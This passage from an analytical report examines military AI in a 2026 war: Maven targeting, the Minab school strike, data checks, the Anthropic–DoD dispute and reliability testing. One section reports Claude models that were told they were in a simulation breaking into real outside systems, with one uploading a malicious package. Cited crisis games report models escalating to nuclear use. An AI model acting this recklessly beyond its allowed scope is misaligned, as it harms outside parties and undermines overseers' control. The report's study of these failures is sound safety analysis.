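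Language models also invent facts. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. When asked about things that do not exist, they invented an answer up to 94 percent of the time. Those rates are for older models answering from memory, and a model given the relevant documents should do better. The range is still wide enough that a developer would have to measure the error rate for each task.

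### Operation Epic Fury

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on February 28, 2026. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the US campaign, Operation Epic Fury. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that US forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days and that the number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September.

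A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but people did not necessarily spend that long on each one, because many work in parallel and staff had prepared some targets long before the war. With so many targets, much depends on the reviewers. If 1% of 13,000 proposed targets were wrong, reviewers who caught 90% of the 130 errors would let 13 through, and reviewers who caught half would let 65 through.

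Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said during the war that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, according to DefenseScoop. But witnesses at a congressional hearing in September said that human approval may not ensure control over decisions that AI has shaped (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

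### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported that it killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

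A preliminary US military inquiry also found the United States responsible, The New York Times (2026) reported in March. The school building had once been part of the Iranian base next to it. Officers at Central Command created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Cooper told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026).

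No investigation has published a finding on what part AI played. The Pentagon had not released its report as of November 26, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The available information comes from people involved in the internal review who spoke to Bloomberg. According to EconoTimes, they said that military records still labeled the school as a military facility, that Maven recommended it as a target, and that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. They did not say that the software ordered the strike.

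It is also unclear whether Claude handled this target. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that, based on the New York Times's reporting, the strike did not necessarily involve the part of Maven that runs on Claude. Sources who spoke to Semafor for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people.

The error predated the war. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and wrote a note, but the people choosing targets never saw it because their systems were not connected, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that, according to CNN's sources, senior officials also ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence.

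A tool without AI would have passed on the same wrong record. Lawfare argues on similar grounds that the presence of AI is not the real problem. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that speed is part of the problem, because AI turned faulty intelligence into decisions faster and left fewer chances to verify it. The two arguments are compatible, since an old record does the most damage when nobody has time to question it.

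Staff may also have relied on a check that did not exist. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites American media reports that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. A hazard analysis would have required someone to write down who or what performs this check, which could have exposed the gap before the war.

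Central Command, the DoD's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. Maven can now flag anomalies in the intelligence behind a target and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. It still cannot correct an outdated entry in the military's main databases, so the same wrong record could reappear in a later target list.

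### What fail-safe means for advice

A weapon can often fail safely by holding fire. A command tool doesn't fire anything, so its designers have to make sure that a failure leaves the target list in a state of acceptable risk. One way is to treat every target as unapproved until recent evidence supports it, and to withdraw approval automatically when that evidence gets too old. A target then comes off the list when data is missing. If targets instead stayed on the list until someone objected, a note objecting to a target would have no effect if nobody read it.

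This default suits planned strikes on buildings, since most such strikes can wait a day, but it does not suit warnings. If a tool withholds a doubtful report of an incoming missile, the people in the barracks may die, so the tool should show the report and mark it as doubtful.

Under the DoD's safety standard, the right rating for such a tool depends on how the staff work as well as on the software. Software that only informs an operator is in control category 4, with an index of 3 even for a catastrophic hazard, so nobody has to analyze its code. But that category makes sense only if the operator has other information. If a reviewer sees only the tool's summary, the argument that put the munition's network in category 2 at best applies here too, and the index becomes 1. The rating can therefore change if the staff work differently when a war speeds up.

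### Checks on the data behind a target

Source tracing links every statement in a target file to the record it came from, with the date and author. Ordinary software can confirm that the record exists and that the coordinates match. The links can also show when several reports have one origin. Suppose a building is as likely to be military as civilian, and a report is four times as likely to call it military if it is military than if it is civilian. Three independent reports calling it military raise the probability that it is to 98 percent. If all three copied one database entry, they count as a single report, and the probability is only 80 percent.

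Tracing data back to the original record does not show whether that record is still true. A data-age limit is meant to guard against outdated records. For example, 2 percent of the buildings on a target list might change use each year.

| Age of the latest evidence | Chance that the use has changed | Outdated records among 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.2% | 2 |
| 1 year | 2% | 20 |
| 7 years | 13% | 132 |

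The time limit has to run from the last time someone observed the building. If approving the target again without new evidence restarts it, the limit gives no protection. In a letter to the secretary of defense, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) wrote that the school at Minab "continued to be revalidated" after the analyst raised concerns in 2019.

A warning that data are old is weaker than an interlock, because officials under pressure can dismiss it. The software could refuse to put an expired target into a strike plan until an analyst attaches a new image or a named officer accepts the risk. But if thousands of entries expire in the first week of a war, there may not be enough satellites or analysts to refresh them, and officers may begin to override the limit routinely. Commanders would have to keep the target list short enough to maintain.

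A no-strike check should run in ordinary software after the model has finished, so that the model cannot bypass it. The check's data matter as much as its code, because a no-strike list drawn from a database that mislabels a school as a barracks will repeat the error, which is a common-cause failure. Just Security points out that the school at Minab had been online for years and that its civilian use was visible in public satellite images. A check against public maps and school websites might have stopped the strike if a conflict between sources triggered a hold.

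A language model has more trouble abstaining than an image classifier does, because it can write a fluent paragraph about a building it has no information about. Testers can measure this problem by putting fictitious units and sites in the tool's data requests and counting how often the model describes them anyway. A simple rule outside the model could force it to abstain, as it could for an image classifier. For example, the rule could block any ranking when the file has no recent image.

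A second analyst helps if they start from the raw images instead of the tool's summary. If each analyst misses 20 percent of wrong targets and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 4 percent. If half of each analyst's misses come from the same outdated record, together they miss about 11 percent. Semafor's account of Minab fits the second case, because reviewers who didn't compare new satellite photos with old ones would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

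The staffing is feasible, at least on paper. At 20 minutes per target, 1,000 targets a day would take 333 hours, or 42 analysts on eight-hour shifts. Maven has more than 100,000 users, though few have the right training. EconoTimes, summarizing a Bloomberg investigation, reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the school before the strike. It linked their absence partly to staff cuts.

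Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up this type of error. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the result after a strike. Without those checks, a military cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. There is little public evidence on this question. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Harm rose in that period, but a change in the number or type of strikes could have been the cause.

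### Language models in crisis simulations and planning

Checks on data cannot show whether a model's advice is wise. Researchers have studied that by having language models play leaders in simulated crises.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had each of five models control eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Every day, each country chose from 27 kinds of action, from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models showed some escalation, in patterns that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a country launched nuclear weapons.

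Newer models were no more cautious in a harsher setting. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games, and no model chose to give in or withdraw. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but far more aggressive in games with a deadline. A tester who ran only the open-ended games would have missed this change.

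Neither experiment had a human comparison group, so the results cannot show that people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared AI models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts largely agreed on the general approach but differed significantly on individual actions.

These games may exaggerate the danger. Nothing real was at stake, the scenarios put players close to war, and companies have since released stronger models. In a command tool, an officer would also choose among the options a model drafts. But if most of those options would escalate the conflict, a tired staff may never consider an alternative the model left out.

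In one of the US Air Force's 2025 planning experiments, software drafted ten plans in about eight seconds, while human planners needed about 16 minutes for three. A general who worked on the project said not all of the software's plans were viable. If a planner needs five minutes to check each plan, checking all ten takes 50 minutes, about three times as long as the human planners took to write their three. The software saves time only if staff check less or the plans are reliable enough to need less checking.

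### When a model has been told that the world is simulated

Developers test command tools in exercises, where a model's reckless actions should do no real harm. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four cases in which this assumption failed. Testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and the models broke into real outside systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

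Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned, meaning it went against what the developers intended. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

These were cybersecurity tests, but a military test range has the same weak point. The White House's memorandum NSPM-11 calls for a test range for AI, if Congress provides the money. Telling the model that "this is an exercise" only gives it text to read, which cannot serve as a barrier between the test and live systems. The range needs a network with no physical connection to live weapons or operational databases, and testers who do not rely on the model to notice a mistake in the setup.

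A model that has gone through thousands of exercises might also treat a real crisis as an exercise. Testers could look for this by running the same scenario with and without an exercise label and comparing the advice. If the advice changes, results from labeled exercises are poor evidence of what the tool would recommend in a war.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the DoD

A command tool that depends on an outside company's model can also fail because of that company's actions. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the DoD in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic insisted that Claude not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the DoD wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes."

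Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because its chief executive, Amodei, considers today's models too unreliable for them. Reliability depends on the task, and the claim is strongest for open-ended tasks, such as deciding which vehicles in a town to attack. The invented facts, the effect of deadlines on GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's own incidents all support the claim for such tasks. However, none of those tests put a model in a weapon, and the claim may stop being true as models improve.

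Anthropic accepted Claude's use in tools where a person approves each strike. The safety of that limit depends on what the person can see. If reviewers have little time and no independent information, they will miss most of the model's errors, and the model has to be almost as reliable as one that fires without approval.

The DoD argued that the military could not rely on a company that might "pull the plug" at any time because of its "ideological" views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In March 2026, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. It issued separate designations under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief, and Anthropic challenged each one separately.

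Courts have ruled differently on Anthropic's two designations. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the DoD had sufficient grounds to see Claude's continued integration into its systems as a national security risk. The court found "ample support" for the designation (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

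In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. The judges considered whether the designations were lawful and did not decide whether Claude is reliable enough to run an autonomous weapon.

### Who may switch off a model

NSPM-11, a White House memorandum, requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to disable, degrade or materially modify, without the government's knowledge and approval, an AI system that the military depends on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but can grant waivers of up to a year.

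The word "capability" makes this an engineering requirement as well as a legal one. The DoD would have to run the model on computers it controls, with no remote license check or automatic updates. A company's promise not to interfere would not be enough if its servers could still cut off the model.

There are good safety reasons for the rule. A supplier's off switch is a single point of failure for every unit that uses the model, and an enemy who stole the company's credentials could also use the switch. A sudden shutdown is acceptable if staff are planning next week's strikes but could be deadly if the model is helping to sort incoming missiles. The ban on unapproved changes also gives the DoD a chance to test each update before approving it. This matters because a company may fix one fault in its model and unknowingly create another, and tests of the old version are weak evidence of how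 the new one will behave.

The case against the rule is that the supplier may be the first to learn of a dangerous defect. Suppose a company discovers that someone poisoned its training data, so that the model rates a certain type of building as hostile. Under the rule, the company could warn the DoD but could not stop the model. Officials would have to act on the warning, perhaps in the middle of a campaign that depends on the tool. Officials reportedly ignored warnings about old intelligence before Minab, which gives reason to doubt that they would always act.

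Supporters can answer that a company should not decide in wartime which military systems work, since nobody elected it and it cannot see the battlefield. Critics can reply that a company should at least be able to refuse certain uses in advance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* separates these two issues. The rule settles who controls a deployed system, but not what the system may lawfully do. The privacy group EPIC is harsher, arguing in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to rights and civil liberties.

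A design could keep most of both benefits. The supplier would have no off switch but would have to report defects to an office outside the chain of command that uses the tool. That office could suspend the model, and the DoD would keep an earlier, tested version ready to replace it. NSPM-11 does not forbid this, but Kane and Chaudhry note that the memorandum neither makes an office responsible for ensuring that AI is reliable and controllable nor funds that work.

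Having more suppliers also reduces dependence on any one company. In May the DoD raised the number of companies with frontier models cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. A second model is a useful backup only if testers have tried it in the same tool, because it may fail on different inputs. The DoD's January 2026 strategy requires the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release, which leaves little time for such testing.

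### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

The DoD's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover command tools. The CSIS analysts Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose that it cover software that can select and engage targets by itself, by counting such software as an autonomous weapon. They reason that the decision to strike is moving from the drone to the software that directs it. One program may eventually direct thousands of drones, so a single error could spread much further than a fault in one munition.

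The proposal is mainly about future tools. Bondar and Mande describe Maven as software for intelligence and targeting that was not built to plan missions, keep aircraft apart or direct thousands of drones in real time. As long as an officer approves every target, Maven would at most resemble a semi-autonomous weapon, so only the directive's design and testing requirements would apply. For a command tool, these could include clear feedback on the system's status and limits on the time and area of an attack. A limit on the age of the data would be a natural addition.

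Bondar and Mande want the US military to start experimenting now and to systematically evaluate how the software behaves and where it fails. They warn that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture." They also think the military should own the software that directs its drones, partly to protect itself from decisions by company executives. Their proposal would bring more software under safety rules and give the government more control over suppliers.

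The main difficulty is deciding how much the directive should cover. Bondar and Mande propose covering every agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That might include a weather forecast or a fuel database, which would leave reviewers less time for the programs that matter most. A narrower rule could cover software that names a target, supplies its coordinates or ranks it for attack. This would include Maven, even if an officer approves each strike, but not the weather forecast.

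## What testing can and cannot prove

If the DoD's directive covered targeting software, that software would also have to meet the directive's testing requirements. One failed test shows that a system can fail, but it takes a long run of successful tests to show that it rarely fails, and a longer run to support a stronger claim.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a munition has a probability p of attacking the wrong object on each mission. The chance of n missions in a row without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need a run so long that a munition with a failure rate of p would complete it only 5 percent of the time:

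(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

When p is small, n is close to 3/p.

| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed, all without a failure |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 29 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

If every trial used up a $100,000 munition, 2,995 trials would cost about $300 million. All of them would also have to succeed to support the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Testers who decide in advance to allow one failure need about 4,740 trials to support the same claim.

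The 95 percent means that a munition averaging at least one failure per 1,000 missions would pass the test at most one time in 20. People often misread it as the probability that the munition meets the claim.

### Assumptions that war breaks

The formula holds only if the trials are independent, take place under the conditions in which troops will use the weapon, and all test the same system.

Trials are often less independent than they look. Suppose testers fly 3,000 passes over a range, 100 a day for 30 days. Passes on the same day share the same light and weather, so they tend to succeed or fail together. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.1, the 3,000 passes are equivalent to only 3,000 / 10.9 ≈ 275 independent ones. That supports a claimed failure rate of about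 1 in 92, not 1 in 1,000. An enemy makes the problem worse by reusing a decoy that has worked once.

A network's error rate can change in a new theater of war because the conditions are different. Suppose a network mislabels 1 vehicle in 10,000 in open desert and 1 in 100 in towns. If 1 percent of the test vehicles are in towns, its overall error rate in testing is about 1 in 5,000. In a war where half the vehicles are in towns, the same network's error rate is about 1 in 200.

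Enemies also choose conditions that testers did not try. Nieberg (2026) reports in *Drones built to look like birds evaded detection* that an American company's bird-shaped drones went undetected at a US Air Force exercise. A detector's record against ordinary drones would be poor evidence of how well it finds bird-shaped ones.

Retraining changes the system, so strictly speaking, testers must restart the count of successful trials from zero. They would have to run about 100 trials a day to complete 2,995 within the DoD's 30-day limit for adopting new frontier models.

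### Butler and Finelli's limit

Testing cannot prove the most demanding reliability claims, even under ideal conditions. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA's Langley Research Center, made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example is a flight control program that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. A single copy would have to run for 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before testers could expect to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years.

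Butler and Finelli considered several ways around the problem, including fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experiment they cite, a program's probability of failing on a given input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the goal, and the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

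Separate teams can also write three versions of the program, with the system using the majority output. If each version fails once in a million inputs, independently, the chance that at least two fail together is about 3p², or 3 in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would produce. Testing cannot rule out rarer shared failures. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, testers would probably not see it happen in 100 years of running them.

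Testing faster than real time works better, but only for slow systems. The expected test time is

D = R × K × t / P,

where R is the time needed to test one input, K the number of inputs per hour in real use, t the length of the mission in hours, and P the allowed probability of failure per mission. With a tenth of a second per test, a program that receives one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing to meet the same goal. A flight control program receives about ten inputs a second, which is why its test would take a million years.

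These results do not rule out more modest claims. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that engineers can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defense laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. A large test program can easily support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for a munition.

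A munition's decision to attack is also infrequent, since it may come only once per flight. Testers could replay three million recorded scenes in three and a half days at a tenth of a second each, but it is difficult to obtain that many independent, correctly labeled scenes that resemble the next war.

### Ways to need fewer live trials

Simulation is the most common answer to the limits of live testing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes running simulated missions faster than real time, over "trillions of scenarios." But the results are only as accurate as the simulator. Suppose one real mission in 1,000 involves something the simulator leaves out, such as smoke from burning tires, and the software fails in a tenth of those missions. Its real failure rate is then at least 1 in 10,000, even if it completes three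 million simulated missions without failing. Live trials are still necessary to find where the simulation is wrong.

Engineers can also count evidence from before the test. If they judge that experience with an earlier version is worth 2,000 successful trials, they need only 995 more to reach the 2,995. That judgment is the weak point of the method. On April 6, 2026, a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet that General Atomics builds for the US Air Force, crashed shortly after takeoff. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and center of gravity.

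*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026) quotes the company's president, David Alexander, as saying that its standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties. But that autopilot was for aircraft that do not maneuver hard. The YFQ-42A had a new one for fighter maneuvers, which had flown only about 43 times. Even 43 flights without a crash would have supported only a claim of fewer than 1 crash in 15 flights.

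A formal proof shows mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input, not just a tested sample. Engineers can write such a proof for a simple monitor such as a geofence check. The proof covers only what the specification describes, and nobody has written a complete specification of what a bus looks like to a camera.

A staged release starts where failures do little harm and expands as successes accumulate. After 299 flights without a failure, for example, an army could claim a failure rate below 1 in 100, which may be good enough for a drone that carries water across empty desert. The same record would not justify flying the drone armed over a town, because the conditions and the harm from a failure would be different.

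### How the DoD tests AI

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building a system, to find faults they can fix. Operational testing shows whether ordinary troops can use the system successfully in realistic conditions. According to CSIAC (2025), a DoD information center, the DoD's manuals set out what testers must do and its guidebooks explain how.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of AI. It divides the data into four sets:

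| Data set | Purpose | Do the developers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | To train the model | Yes |
| Validation | To check its learning and adjust its settings | Yes |
| Test | To measure the finished model | Yes, they share it with the testers |
| Independent test | To measure performance in realistic operations | No |

Developers who can see the test data may adjust the model until it does well on those examples and no others. The withheld set must therefore share no examples with the other three and include cases unlike the training data. This safeguard depends on where the images come from. If testers photograph the same trucks on the same range, a network that has learned to recognize the ground will still score well.

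The manual also requires tests against deliberate attacks, including poisoned training data. DARPA's SABER exercises could supply some of the techniques. Test plans must list the measurements that testers will repeat when sensors, data or threats change, and testers must help commanders detect such changes after the system enters service. These rules address the problem that test results are weaker evidence when a system keeps changing, but they do not specify how many trials a retrained model needs.

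The Department of Defense wrote the manual mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples. Its largest gap is that it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. It therefore does not apply to language models that rank targets or to controllers that learn to dogfight in simulation.

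Two guidebooks from 2025 cover developmental testing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) deals with AI in general, while the later one covers autonomous systems and excludes decision aids that do not physically act. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reports the release of a manual on testing systems against cyberattack.

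The guidebook on autonomous systems estimates that such a system might meet billions to trillions of conditions and scenarios. Just twelve conditions, such as wind, light and terrain, with eight settings each would give 8¹² combinations, or about 69 billion.

Combinatorial testing, which the manual recommends, reduces the work by covering every small combination of settings instead of every complete scenario. Testers need at least 64 runs, and usually somewhat more, to try each pair of settings once. These runs will reveal a network that fails in snow at dusk, but may miss one that fails only in snow at dusk near a river. The method measures how many conditions testers have covered, not how often the system will fail in use.

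According to the Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems, no single test method can provide enough evidence. The guidebook recommends combining simulation, formal analysis, live tests and monitoring into an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe and effective. An assurance case can show which claims lack evidence. But if the simulator and the live tests miss the same kinds of failure, agreement between them adds little evidence, just as a second safety barrier adds little protection if the same fault can disable both.

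### Fewer testers and slow reform

The DoD's test organizations developed mainly to test hardware. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the Air Force, reports that the service set up its test center in 1951 to centralize and standardize the testing of aircraft, missiles and other systems and to reduce accidents. Such a center can spend years testing one aircraft design, but it cannot spend years testing a model that its developers retrain every month.

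The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which issued the 2024 manual, oversees operational testing across the DoD and is independent of the programs it reviews. In a May 2025 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size, saying that some of its work was redundant. The military services still run their own operational tests, but the cut left fewer independent people to notice when a test plan avoids difficult cases.

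In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the DoD's test policies with the practices of leading companies. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) finds that the policies for most weapon spending largely lacked four of those practices:

- involving testers early
- testing in repeated rounds as the design changes
- using digital twins, which are virtual copies of a system, and the linked data behind them
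- collecting feedback from users throughout

GAO made 13 recommendations to put these practices into policy. The DoD and the services accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one, which was that the Navy require formal agreements for getting users' feedback during tests. Instead, the Navy plans to recommend that program managers invite fleet representatives to their test planning teams.

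GAO was mainly concerned with the speed of development, not the safety of AI. Still, repeated testing suits a model that keeps changing, and testers who join a program early can secure access to its data. Those who don't may struggle to get it. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that Air Force officials working on the T-7A, a crewed training jet, had trouble getting data promptly and transferring large files under cybersecurity rules.

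All 13 recommendations were still open in March 2026. The DoD and the Air Force planned to revise their test policies by the end of 2026, and the Army and Navy by the end of 2027. Changes to the DoD's wider acquisition policies are due by January 2028. In July 2026, GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* repeated that the DoD had not fully carried out its recommendations on testing and related policies. Most of the programs it reviewed also reported workforce problems and had not replaced staff who left.

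### What test accidents have revealed

In July 2025 a drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix the software, a second drone boat hit its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain was rescued from the water and declined medical attention.

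Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, reported that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. This account of the causes relies on one unnamed person with direct knowledge, and the Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit later paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers, but the pause does not establish that the company's software was at fault.

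If the unnamed source is right, the fault lay partly in the connection between the boats and the software, so testing each separately would not have been enough. Stopping is also unsafe when another boat is approaching and has no information that the first has stopped. An interlock that cut power to the propeller until the crew released the towline would have prevented the towed boat from accelerating, whatever the software did.

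The YFQ-42A crash came from the autopilot, the software that handles basic flying. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) reports that the mission software, or "AI pilot," is a separate program. The crash is therefore weak evidence about learned controllers, though an AI pilot depends on the autopilot to carry out its commands. The loss of a Reaper drone in the Middle East in 2025 has even less to do with AI, because its crew flew it remotely for nearly ten minutes without power before a forced landing (White, *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East*, 2026).

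None of these accidents is known to involve a learned model that selected the wrong target. That is not strong evidence that such errors are rare in tests, because they may be less visible than crashes, which leave wreckage and sometimes a video. When a model mislabels an object on a test range, the only record may be in an unpublished file.

### AI Quantified

DARPA's AI Quantified program aims to replace some of this trial and error with mathematics. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* gives the program's hypothesis that mathematical foundations, combined with better measurement and modeling, can guarantee what an AI system can do, when a capability will or will not appear, and why. In its call for proposals, DARPA asked in particular for guarantees on generative AI, a technology that the DoD's operational testing manual excludes.

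DARPA criticizes current evaluations for resembling quizzes for people. A person who answers a question correctly will usually also get it right when it is slightly reworded, but there is no reason to assume the same of a model. The program therefore focuses on generalization, meaning how well a model performs on cases it has not seen before.

Mathematicians can already give a simple guarantee of this kind. With probability 1 − δ,

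true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)),

where n is the number of independent test cases and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. If a network mislabels 1 percent of 10,000 test images, its true error rate is at most about 2.2 percent, with 95 percent confidence. A million images would reduce the added margin from 1.2 percentage points to 0.12.

This guarantee works for any model, even one that nobody understands. But it assumes that the images the model sees in use come from the same distribution as the test images, and a new theater or an enemy breaks that assumption. A guarantee that still held when conditions changed in a known way would be much more useful. To get one, researchers need to understand what the model has learned, as well as count its mistakes.

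DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* asks the program's theory teams for mathematical results on the factors that affect generalization. The teams must check those results by experiment and write software to demonstrate them. These checks matter because a correct theorem can still be useless if its assumptions never hold in practice or its upper limit on the error rate is close to 100 percent.

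The published results so far are mostly tools. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes software that generates new test questions in text and images, including difficult ones unlike the training data. The company planned to present a poster on the work at a workshop in December 2025. Such tools can help testers identify models that have memorized a benchmark. But they still only sample a model's behavior, and DARPA does not appear to have published a mathematical guarantee for any system the military uses.

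### Does early use teach more than longer testing?

Some officials and companies want to learn by flying sooner. After the YFQ-42A crash, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter programs, said the drone program was set up to learn even from "failing forward." Anduril, which builds the competing YFQ-44A, said flying semi-autonomously from the start would let it "leapfrog" parts of the testing process, according to Losey (2025), in *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy*.

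There is a good case for fielding military AI quickly. Evidence from a test range goes out of date as the enemy adapts, so another year of testing may produce precise results about tactics the enemy no longer uses. Troops also use equipment in ways engineers do not expect. And during a delay, soldiers could die doing a job that a drone could have done.

Helfrich, however, argues for taking risks in development instead of in operations. When an uncrewed prototype crashes in the desert, the program loses money, but engineers learn from the crash. That is a reason to test more boldly, but not to send an unproven weapon to war. The Air Force can also learn from ordinary users before it puts a system into service. In April 2026, airmen who were neither engineers nor test pilots flew the YFQ-44A from Edwards Air Force Base in an exercise.

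If testers can run 20 trials a day, they would need 150 days to complete 2,995 trials. A fleet in service that flies 500 missions a day would complete that many missions in six days. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, those missions would include about three failures, which may mean three lost loads for supply drones or three attacks on civilians for loitering munitions.

The fleet's missions also count as evidence only if someone finds out what happened. A drone crash is easy to notice, but a crew that hits a bus by mistake may record it as a destroyed truck. If investigators check one mission in ten at random, 2,995 missions provide about 300 usable trials, enough to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 100. If they check mainly the missions that seemed to go well, the evidence is weaker still.

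GAO found that 18 of 40 programs that joined the DoD's rapid development route between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology. Nine programs that began with several immature technologies made limited progress in developing them. These programs include much more than AI, and software is quicker to change than an engine, but the record does not suggest that joining before the technology is ready reliably speeds delivery.

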